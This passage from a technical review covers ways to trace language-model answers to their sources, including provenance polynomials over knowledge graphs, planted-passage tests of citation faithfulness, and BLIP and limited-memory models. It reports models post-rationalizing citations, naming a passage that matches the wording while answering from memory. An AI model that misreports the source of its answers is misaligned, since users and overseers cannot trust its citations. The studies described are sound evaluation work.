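A language model next translates the question into SPARQL, the standard query language for these graphs, and the GraphDB database runs the query. To get the polynomial, the system uses a method called NPCS, which rewrites the query so that its output has an extra column. *Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries* (Asma, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) explains the rewriting. The rewritten query joins the identifiers of statements that match the same step with plus signs, and multiplies the resulting expressions when it combines two steps. Existing database software can run the rewritten query without modification.

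Asma and colleagues prove that the rewritten query returns a correct polynomial for every answer and leaves no answer out. They report around 10% extra running time, though complex queries took considerably longer.

When a user asks which country the director of the film *Kafr Kasem* came from, the database returns "Lebanese" and the product of two identifiers, one for the statement naming the director and one for the statement giving his nationality. Selecting an identifier highlights the supporting words in the source passage.

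### What 400 questions revealed

El Amrani and Galárraga tested the system on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts to answer. The table shows how many questions reached each stage.

| Stage | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| Database returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
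| Answer had a readable polynomial | 193 | 118 | 311 |
| Every statement led to its source text | 193 | 118 | 311 |

Traces failed only before the system had a polynomial, mostly because MuSiQue queries ran but returned no results. Another 16 MuSiQue questions got an answer but no polynomial, and the paper does not explain why.

These figures are probably much better than a user would get. The system built each graph only from the passages the benchmark marks as relevant, so it did not have to search for them. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also saw the expected answer and the reasoning behind it while it extracted statements and wrote queries. El Amrani and Galárraga acknowledge that the test does not show how the system would handle new questions. They also do not report how many of the 327 answers were correct or how common each kind of error was.

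One question asks which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The answer, India, is correct, and the trace gives the right location for the word "Indian" in the source passage. But "Indian" describes the film there, so the passage does not support the statement the model extracted about the director.

Another question asks when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The database returned the correct year, 1986, from two statements that the text supports, but the query never established that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game. Showing the model the expected answer may have encouraged this error, since the model could then write a query that returned 1986 without checking who the publisher was.

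A benchmark that scored only final answers would have counted both as successes. The trace revealed the errors only because someone read the passages and queries.

### What the database guarantees

The guarantee covers the derivation from the stored statements. The language model's judgement remains on either side of it.

| Step | Who performs it | What is guaranteed | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
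| Text to statements | Language model, with code to locate quotations | Evidence accepted as exact is in the passage | The statement may not follow from it |
| Question to query | Language model | The query is valid SPARQL | It may ask a different question |
| Query to answer | Database | The answer follows from the stored statements | Nothing, unless the software has a bug |
| Answer to polynomial | Rewritten query | The polynomial records how this query derived the answer | The rewriting does not cover every kind of query |

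GraphRAGProv uses sources in a stronger way than quotation systems do. GopherCite could write an answer from memory and then find a quotation to match. In GraphRAGProv, the polynomial contains the statements the database used, and removing them has a predictable effect. SymGen achieved the same for single values copied from a record, and GraphRAGProv extends this to answers that combine several records.

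Parametric memory can still enter through the extraction step. If a model learned in training that a director is Indian, it can write that statement and attach the nearest occurrence of the word "Indian" as its source. The database would then use a fact that came from the model's weights. Whether extracted statements come from the text therefore still depends on how the model behaves.

### What gets lost between text and data

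Extraction can also leave things out. *SocraticKG* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes questions and answers about a text, then turns them into statements. The answers contained few invented facts, but some were shallow. One listed military technologies such as precision strikes and real-time surveillance without explaining the causal mechanism the question was about. Another omitted the text's specific examples, such as discrimination based on genetic traits.

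Extraction can also drop qualifications. A model could reduce the sentence about early reports that a drug prevents strokes to "drug, prevents, strokes" and support every part with an exact quotation. A three-part statement has no room for "have not held up in larger trials", so the model would have to record that in a separate statement.

Another common problem is that one person or thing gets two identifiers. GraphRAGProv could not find when the father of a man named Aldobrandino was born. The model had extracted both the family relationship and the date but stored them under different identifiers for the father, so the query could not connect them.

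According to El Amrani and Galárraga, an earlier system called KAG, which builds a graph from text, answered from that graph in 34% of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18% on MuSiQue. It searched the text when the graph produced nothing. GraphRAGProv returned answers to 97% and 67% of questions. The set-ups differ, but GraphRAGProv's access to the expected answers probably explains part of the gap.

Writing the query is difficult even when the graph is good. *KGVoyager* (2026) examined 156 cases in which a model querying an existing knowledge graph got nothing right in three attempts. In 36% of them, the problem was in generating or running the query, nearly always because the model had stopped too early. Another 31% involved reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong entity or property, omitting a condition, or connecting statements incorrectly. *KG2Code* (2026) found that SPARQL queries generated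 by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, returned no answer to 49% of questions on one benchmark and 70% on another. Fine-tuning reduced these figures to 29% and 62%.

### Restricting a model to paths in the graph

Constrained decoding lets a model use a knowledge graph without writing queries. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has a model write a chain of facts but masks every token that would depart from the graph. Before the model starts, software collects all paths of up to two steps from the people or things named in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, a structure that shows which tokens can follow the text so far. A small model trained for the task writes ten paths within these limits, each with a possible answer. A larger model then reads them and writes the final answer without a mask.

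Every path is therefore real by construction, and the researchers confirmed this for all correct answers in their tests. On one benchmark, when they removed the mask, only 48.1% of correct answers came with a real path, but the system answered about as many questions correctly. Real paths therefore seem to have contributed little to the answers on that benchmark.

In one of their examples, the model's answer didn't follow from the path it wrote. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model without the mask wrote a path stating that he was born in Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. With the mask, the path also correctly led to Mobile, but the design doesn't force the answer to follow from the path.

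A real path can also fail to establish the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the masked model went from Ferguson to one of his children, then to that child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but two people can have a child without being married. *Labyrinth* had the same problem, with true facts that together did not establish what the question asked.

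*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the mask only while the model writes a fact, and lifts it between facts so the model can comment on what it has found. Each new fact must connect to something in the question or in an earlier fact. The mask reduced the share of facts that broke these rules from between 11% and 20%, depending on the model, to zero. But the chains of facts only partly matched the benchmark's reference chains, with F1 scores between 69 and 80. The models also answered from memory when the graph contained no plausible answer.

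The unmasked final step is a major source of error. *Reward on Path* (2026) analysed the failures of another system that generates paths and then has a model answer from them. In more than half of the failures on each of its two benchmarks, the system had generated the right path, but the model did not give the full correct answer.

GraphRAGProv avoids this last problem because the database produces the answer. The path systems tolerate errors better, since the larger model can ignore a bad path and they don't need a valid query, but their guarantee covers only the path, not the answer.

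### Questions these systems cannot answer

None of these systems can derive an answer from facts that are missing from the graph. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) points out that query-based methods need complete graphs and do not use the language model's knowledge. Leaving out that knowledge is an advantage for someone who wants to trace every answer, but it means more unanswered questions. Luo and colleagues' two-step limit also excludes longer chains, even when the graph contains every link.

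Counting is a separate difficulty because NPCS does not produce polynomials for counts, sums or averages, although SPARQL can compute them. The method that preceded it, described in *Computing How-Provenance for SPARQL Queries via Query Rewriting* (Hernández, Galárraga and Hose, 2021), had the same restriction. A database could therefore report how many films a director made without being able to show which statements it had counted. Counting is even harder for methods that look for the answer among the entities in a graph. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which uses the large public knowledge graph Wikidata, excludes counts and yes/no questions because their answers are not items in the graph.

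Questions about why something happened or how strong the evidence is also fit poorly, because extraction tends to lose the explanations and qualifications needed to answer them.

The polynomial can't explain a negative answer, because an empty result has no derivation and so no polynomial. GopherCite had nothing to quote for the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A query over a database of every president's occupations would correctly return nothing, but that result would look the same as the failed search for Aldobrandino's father. Someone would have to inspect the graph and the query directly to tell the two apart.

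NPCS can better explain missing results when a query explicitly excludes something, such as a query for German cities not on the Rhine. It adds a subtraction sign to the polynomials and can identify the statement that places Cologne on the river as the reason Cologne is missing. Without that statement, the database would wrongly include Cologne, with a valid derivation, because it treats missing facts as false.

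## The planted-passage experiments and BLIP: whether the cited text was used

GraphRAGProv can list the statements behind an answer because its database computes the answer by fixed rules. When a language model writes the answer, no component records which passages affected it, so researchers have to change the input and rerun the model to find out.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document is in the source set (pointer validity), supports the statement (support), and causally affects it (source use). Earlier evaluations had mostly measured support.

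Their example of post-rationalization uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 says the capital is Berlin, while document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers from memory might cite document 1, as a faithful model would. Or it might cite document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, which would make the citation wrong as well as unfaithful.

Wallat and colleagues do not think any single test can establish faithfulness, but they derive two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in another way, for example from memory. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment tests the effect of irrelevant material.

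### The planting test

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The researchers ran a compressed version that fits on one processor. They gave it questions people had typed into Google, taken from the Natural Questions collection, each with five short Wikipedia passages. Following Cohere's recommended prompt, the model predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations. The answer comes before its citations, as GopherCite's claims come before their quotations.

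The researchers took a cited phrase (usually two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin") from each answer, appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. A phrase like this states no fact by itself, so a model that cites documents for their meaning should ignore it.

Command R+ cited the altered document for the planted phrase 57% of the time when it had identified the document as relevant but had not cited it, 55% when it had cited the document for something else, and 12% (116 of 936 cases) when the document was a random one. The researchers counted only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened in 63% to 70% of runs.

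The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the model cited the passage containing the planted words in 57% of one group of altered prompts. It did not measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

### The controlled repetition

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. The researchers took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage. They then checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage.

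In one case, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Another of the five passages summarized a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the cartoon summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

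The repetition added a control, in which the model receives the same passages without the planted words. The effect of the planting is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The researchers used Natural Questions and three other collections. QAMPARI and HAGRID also draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text.

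| Passage that received the words | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited, effect | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Taken from another question, effect | 10.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Already cited for another sentence, raw rate for a citation anywhere | 84% | 79% | 82% | 90% |
| Already cited for another sentence, effect on the matching sentence | 13.0% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 10.6% |

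For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate has to be zero. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose its most probable token, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. For passages taken from another question, the researchers had to measure the control rate, and the model cited the passage in 17 of 7,625 runs.

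The control matters most for the raw rates of 79% to 90%. These rates are high because the researchers deliberately selected passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so they don't show that nearly all citations are unreliable. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the rate without planted words is 100%, so planting lowered it. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gives an effect of 11% to 20%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for already cited documents does not have this problem, since they looked for citations attached to the planted phrase.

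### Why 14% does not replace 57%

The 57% and 14.0% figures both come from Natural Questions and from passages the model had retrieved but not cited. The models differ in size, training and how they produce citations. Command R+ could also attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document and still cite the original. Qwen had to choose a single source for each sentence, and a planted passage counted only if it replaced the original.

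The studies also counted differently, because the repetition included every altered prompt, whether or not the original phrase came back. If the 57% has the same basis as the 12%, counting every prompt would reduce it to between 36% and 40%, still far above 14%. The control does not explain the gap either, because its rate is zero for these passages as long as the model answers the same prompt the same way. Nobody has run both models under the same conditions, so the gap could come from the models, the citation format or both. The low rate on RAGTruth suggests that the type of text matters too.

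### Agents trained to answer correctly

The repetition also tested three search agents, models that other groups had trained to search for information before answering. All three started as the same Qwen model and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its searches, but none of the three was rewarded for accurate citations.

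| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

No agent improved measurably. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 10% there. The estimates on RAGTruth are more precise and are hard to reconcile with an improvement of even one percentage point.

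To make the comparison fair, the researchers turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, but the agents may cite differently when they choose their own sources. The agents had also received further training on search tasks, so the study cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the search-task material. Even so, there was little reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve citations when the reward did not depend on them. The researchers suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whose citation follows the planted words.

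### What a moved citation shows

After planting, the passage contains words from the answer. A model told to use only the passages might cite the planted one to follow that instruction, and the researchers did not check by hand how often this was the case. The fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" does not include the role, so it supports nothing, but four words from another sentence might contain the whole answer.

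The planting test measures how easily matching words attract a citation, so it also misses the kind of post-rationalization that is hardest to see. In the Berlin example, it can expose a model that cites the document about nightlife. But a model that answers from memory and cites the document naming the capital would probably pass, because that document is the best match in both wording and meaning. The 86% of citations on Natural Questions that stayed in place are therefore not necessarily faithful.

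van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of such matching inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. This technique is called activation patching, and they score each patch as

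$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component's values into the irrelevant run raises the preference from −2 to 1. The patch restores 3 of the 6 points of difference, so the score is 3/6, or one half.

Whether the model cited a document depended in large part on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could switch the citation on or off. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss would expect if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

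When van Dort and Heuss amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously omitted, and its answers remained about as accurate. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model arrives at its answers, so they could not establish how much the two processes overlap. They also studied one small model with a single document at a time.

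van Dort and Heuss argue that only the model's internals can show whether a citation is faithful, because reading and remembering can produce the same text. This is true of a single answer. Comparing answers to different inputs provides more information, and the simplest comparison is to remove a passage.

### Removing passages

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, hides random parts of the input many times and records how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

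$$\text{score of the original answer} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

Here v is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight w is that part's estimated influence. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few parts matter. Removing the parts with high weights lowers the answer's probability more than removing others. Later methods build on the same idea, but the original is still often used for comparison.

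Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, use a simpler test that removes one document at a time and compares the new answer with the original. Their influence score for a document is

$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

where Δa is the share of distinct words in the two answers that appear in only one of them, and Δc is the same measure for the cited documents. A cited document with a high score counts as "used", and one with a low score as a "hallucinated citation", even though the document exists and may support the answer. An uncited document with a high score is "uncited influential".

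Their worked example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly replied that both were American and cited the two right documents. But when they removed documents one by one, only one of the two cited documents passed the threshold for influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones did. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

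The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score treats rewording as influence. If the answer changed from "yes, both were American" to "both men were American", the two versions would share three of their five distinct words, so Δa would be 0.4 even though the facts are the same. The average score in the example was 0.97 out of 1. With ten documents, the lowest score must have been at least 0.65, so even the cited document classed as weak had a large measured effect. The threshold is normally the median score for that question, so at least half of the documents count as influential however small the differences are.

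A document with a low score may still have affected the answer. Suppose removing a document lowers the probability of the word "American" from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that always chooses the most probable word will still write "American", and the score will be zero. Measuring the probabilities would reveal the effect, but the software that Faizan and Alharthi used did not provide them. They also did not run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions, because each question would have needed 11 runs. How often uncited documents influence answers is therefore unknown.

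### BLIP's search for a sufficient part

Removing a passage shows whether it is necessary, meaning that the answer changes without it. A passage is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees nothing else. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, built BLIP to find a small sufficient part of a long text. They work with journalists who search police records from more than 3,500 cases, covering 1.5 million pages, for the names of officers who used force. A reporter who gets a name from a 35-page file needs to know which few sentences to read.

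Let T be the full text, Q the question, and L(T, Q) the model's answer. A selection of sentences P is what Lin and colleagues call a verifiable provenance if

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q)$$

where ≡ means that the answers are identical or equivalent in meaning. The selection is minimal if deleting any one of its sentences changes the answer.

A long text has too many possible selections to try them all, so BLIP works in two phases. It first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer. It then either adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the answer returns, or starts from the whole ranking and repeatedly halves the range it has to search. If three blocks are enough, adding processes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 blocks in total, while halving processes about ten in its first test alone. Halving takes less computation when the answer needs many blocks, so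 the recommended version starts by adding and switches to halving if about eight blocks are not enough.

In the second phase, BLIP deletes sentences one at a time, starting from the end, and leaves a sentence out if the answer doesn't change. To save time with longer selections, it can delete one sentence, then two, then four, and return to one when the answer changes. It repeats the whole pass until it can't remove any more sentences without changing the answer. The result is always minimal because BLIP has by then tested removing each remaining sentence.

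The minimal selection BLIP finds is not always the smallest one that reproduces the answer. Suppose that, of four sentences, the first alone reproduces the answer and so do the first three together, but no two do. BLIP can reach the group of three and stop, because after deleting any one sentence, the remaining two no longer reproduce the answer. Such cases seem to be rare. In tests with three models, BLIP could nearly always have reached the smaller selection by deleting one sentence at a time.

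On scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens, BLIP reduced the text to 3.3% of its length in about eight seconds. The search cost 1.3 times as much as answering the original question. Deleting sentences one by one from the full text took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the original question.

Models were much worse at finding a sufficient part themselves. Lin and colleagues gave three models a question, its answer and the numbered sentences of the text, and asked which sentences had contributed. On average across five datasets, the chosen sentences alone reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are old by late 2026. In the failed cases, the model may still have named the right evidence but left out a sentence needed for context. In a separate user study, for example, people understood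 that "we employed 29,239 people" in a company report referred to Amazon, but the model needed an earlier sentence with the company's name.

BLIP's success rate is 100% by design, because it never returns a selection that has failed the test. This guarantee depends on the model answering consistently and on another model correctly judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In separate checks, repeated runs nearly always gave equivalent answers, and the judging models were right about 94% of the time.

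BLIP guarantees that the text it returns is enough for the model to produce the answer, but that text may not be enough to satisfy a person. Asked for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, a model could answer 3 from the full list or from the number 3 alone, so BLIP could return that single number as the source. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend BLIP for finding, extracting and combining facts, and advise against relying on it for averages and many questions involving negation. In another of their examples, a model is asked when a scientific paper appeared, and BLIP might select an entry in the paper's reference list with the same year. The model gives the right answer from that entry, but only a reader can see that the entry is for a different paper.

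### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model already knows the date. It may answer "November 1869" even with no source text. The definition of verifiable provenance allows an empty selection, and the published deletion procedure has no rule that keeps the last sentence, so BLIP would delete everything and return an empty result. That would be useful, because the user would learn that the model did not need the documents. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this case.

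The result also depends on the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to answer only from the text, the model may decline when given no text but answer from memory when given any sentence about canals. BLIP could then return a sentence such as "The canal connects two seas" as the minimal provenance for the date. That sentence would pass the test even though it doesn't contain the date, because the model gives the right date with it and no answer without it.

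BLIP is more trustworthy on private records. A model is unlikely to have memorized an officer's name from an unpublished police file, so if it gives the name when shown a text, the text probably contains it. Yes/no questions are harder even in private documents, because a model can guess the answer, and they made up 71% of the questions in the dataset of legal contracts that Lin and colleagues used. Running each question once without any text would identify many answers that the model can remember or guess, and would take little compute compared with the rest of the search.

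The model may have used the documents when it had them even if the result is empty. Kawada and Kellis's formula implies that a passage that agrees with the model's memory might raise the probability of 1869, say from 0.90 to 0.99, without changing a word of the output. Whether the passage then "causally affects" the statement, as Wallat and colleagues' definition requires, depends on whether a change in probability is enough.

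Changing the date in the passage to 1871 makes the passage conflict with the model's memory. If the model now answers 1871, it clearly can use the passage, though it may still have relied on memory before the change, when the two agreed. If it still answers 1869, it may have read the passage and rejected the new date. Wallat and colleagues allow for this, saying that a faithful model may fall back on other evidence or on memory.

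### When two passages say the same thing

Now suppose the model cannot give the date without a source, but passages A and B both state it. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one passage at a time would wrongly suggest that the answer depended on neither. The table compares this case with two others.

| Situation | Remove A | Remove every passage with the date | Smallest sufficient part |
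|---|---|---|---|
| Only A gives the date, and the model does not know it | Answer changes | Answer changes | A |
| A and B give the date, and the model does not know it | No change | Answer changes | A or B |
| Only A gives the date, and the model knows it | No change | No change | Nothing |

Lin and colleagues note that evidence can be repeated, as when the same officers appear in an internal affairs report, a court hearing report and an incident summary. They treat each sufficient selection as a separate minimal provenance. BLIP normally returns one of them, and which one depends on the search, because BLIP favours the higher-ranked block and, within a block, deletes later sentences first. The selection it returns therefore does not show which copy the model relied on.

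BLIP can also look for several selections by repeatedly splitting the text and testing each half. It stops when it has found the requested number or when the user accepts one as good evidence. This search can miss some selections, whereas the polynomials in GraphRAGProv list every copy that the query could have used.

Long documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about reports, financial filings and other documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. The researchers raised their estimate to about a third after human reviewers found copies that the first search had missed. One survey report, for example, gives the same figure in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both on page 34.

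They then selected questions with repeated facts and covered either the marked location or every known copy. The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Answers tested | Marked location covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76% | 20% |

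Between 41% and 56% of the answers survived when the researchers covered the marked location but failed when they covered every copy. Covering only the marked location would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. The samples are small. The true dependence may also be higher, because some answers survived the full covering only because the value was still visible in a figure or a logo.

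Treating a repeated fact as unused can lead a safeguard to reject correct answers. EVICT covers the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues calculate that this rule would withhold 86% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers to questions with repeated facts if the model always cited the marked location. Finding the copies automatically and covering them together closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all of them, although the software missed many copies in the full documents.

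ContextCite has a related problem, because it divides the credit between copies. Suppose the answer scores 1 if at least one of two copies, A and B, is present and 0 otherwise, and the method hides each copy half the time. The score is always 1 when A is present and averages 0.5 when A is hidden, because B is still present half the time. Each copy therefore gets a weight of 0.5, while a single passage with the same fact would get a weight of 1. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When a fact was repeated, the marked location received about a third of the weight it would otherwise have had, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source.

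The answer stays the same as long as one copy remains, so even covering every combination of copies cannot show which one the model read. Publishers who want credit or payment for an answer therefore need a rule for dividing it. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes the Shapley value, which is the average amount a document adds over all the orders in which the documents could arrive. With two identical documents, whichever arrives first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each receives half. The paper presents the low value of duplicates as an incentive to write something new. But if four websites copy a reporter's story and the system retrieves all five versions, the original receives only a fifth of the credit, because the calculation does not depend on who published first.

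## Limited memory language models: moving facts out of the weights

Tests of source use are hardest to interpret when the answer is already in the model's weights. To address this, limited memory language models keep facts such as names and dates in a database outside the network, and their training does little to encode those facts in the weights. If the weights don't contain the date the Suez Canal opened, the model must get it from somewhere else, and software can record that source.

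### Nearest-neighbour models

Earlier designs added an external memory without removing anything from the weights. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over a large collection of text. For every token, they stored the list of numbers with which the network represented the preceding text, along with the token that came next. When the model writes, software finds the 1,024 entries whose numbers are closest to those of the text so far. It turns their next tokens into a probability distribution, in which closer entries count for more, and mixes this with the model's own distribution:

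$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text.

Suppose the model has written "The Suez Canal opened in" and the search returns only three entries. An entry at distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d).

| Stored entry | Next token | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the Suez Canal | 1869 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
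| History of shipping | 1869 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Article on the Corinth Canal | 1893 | 1.9 | 0.20 |

The neighbours give 1869 a probability of 0.80. If the model gives it 0.60, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65. Of that, the weights contribute 0.45, the canal article 0.125 and the shipping history 0.075. The software samples the token from the mixture, so the token has no single source. A link to the canal article alone would leave out the sources of more than four-fifths of the token's probability.

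Deleting the two correct entries would not remove the date either. If only the Corinth entry remained, and the model gave 1893 a probability of 0.10, the mixture would still give 1869 a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.325 for 1893.

The method improved prediction, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 15 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a memory of three billion, reached 13.7, while a model trained on all three billion reached 15.2. Khandelwal and colleagues saw the clearest gains on names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. But *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) showed that combining two of the network's own internal representations recovered 55% of the improvement without any retrieval. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that the stored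 text supplied the answer.

### NEST: copying a span with its origin

Nearest neighbour speculative decoding (NEST) makes longer stretches of an answer traceable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, start from a similar mixture. When the search is confident, the software proposes the chosen token together with the words that follow it in the stored passage. It then decides token by token how much of the proposal to keep, accepting each token with probability

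$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\text{token})}{\gamma \cdot \max_w p(w)}\right)$$

Here p is the probability under the mixture, the maximum is the probability of the mixture's most likely token, and γ controls how lenient the check is. Suppose the next token in the passage has probability 0.02 under the mixture, and the most likely token has probability 0.6. With γ at 0.05, the value used in the main experiments, the software keeps the passage's token two times in three. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the proposal and takes the next token from the mixture instead.

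NEST gives the source passage for each copied span. Between 33.2% and 95.5% of the tokens in an answer were traceable to a source, depending on the model, task and settings, and the copied spans averaged 3.0 to 27.9 tokens. With the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, NEST traced about 59% of tokens, in spans that averaged four to seven tokens.

With spans that short, a sentence can combine pieces from several documents and state something that none of them does. It could copy "The Suez Canal opened in" from one page and "1893" from another, and both links would be correct. NEST raised the share of supported statements in the 70-billion-parameter model's biographies from 34% to 42%, but putting retrieved passages in the prompt instead raised it to 53%. Using both raised it to 59%. NEST also generated text up to 1.8 times as fast as the model alone, because it can accept many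 tokens at once.

The model behind NEST still has all its parametric memory, and the tokens it doesn't copy can come from there.

### One sentence in training

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* ("limited memory" in later versions), changed what goes into the weights during pre-training. They keep general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, because it applies to many people. They put specific facts, such as his mother's name and his date of birth, in a database as triplets of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769).

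To find these facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, the researchers first had GPT-4o annotate a small sample. A second model filtered out annotations that did not follow from the preceding text. The researchers then trained a third model, with eight billion parameters, on the remaining annotations and used it to annotate the whole collection. This produced a database of 54.6 million triplets and a copy of the text with a lookup inserted before each annotated fact.

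The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" now contains the date twice, first as the result of a lookup and then as ordinary text. The table shows what happens to the sentence during training and generation.

| Part of the text | Counts in the training loss | Who supplies it at answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Yes | Model |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Yes | Model |
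| Napoleon, birth date | Yes | Model |
| Marker that requests the value | Yes | Model |
| August 15, 1769 (the looked-up value) | No | Database software |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No | Database software |
| August 15, 1769 (in the sentence) | Yes | Model |

The training loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For an ordinary model, it is the sum of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "August" a probability of 0.01, the loss for that token is 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to make the date more likely next time. Over many repetitions, the model memorizes it. Zhao and colleagues leave the looked-up values out:

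$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in I} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The set I contains every position except the values and the closing markers. A wrong prediction of the looked-up date therefore adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push the model to store the date in its weights. The second copy of the date still counts, but the model can predict it by copying the value from a few tokens earlier. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, the loss is only about 0.02 per token, and memorizing the date would reduce it very little. Training instead rewards the model for opening a lookup at the right place and writing the right query.

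### The same sentence at answer time

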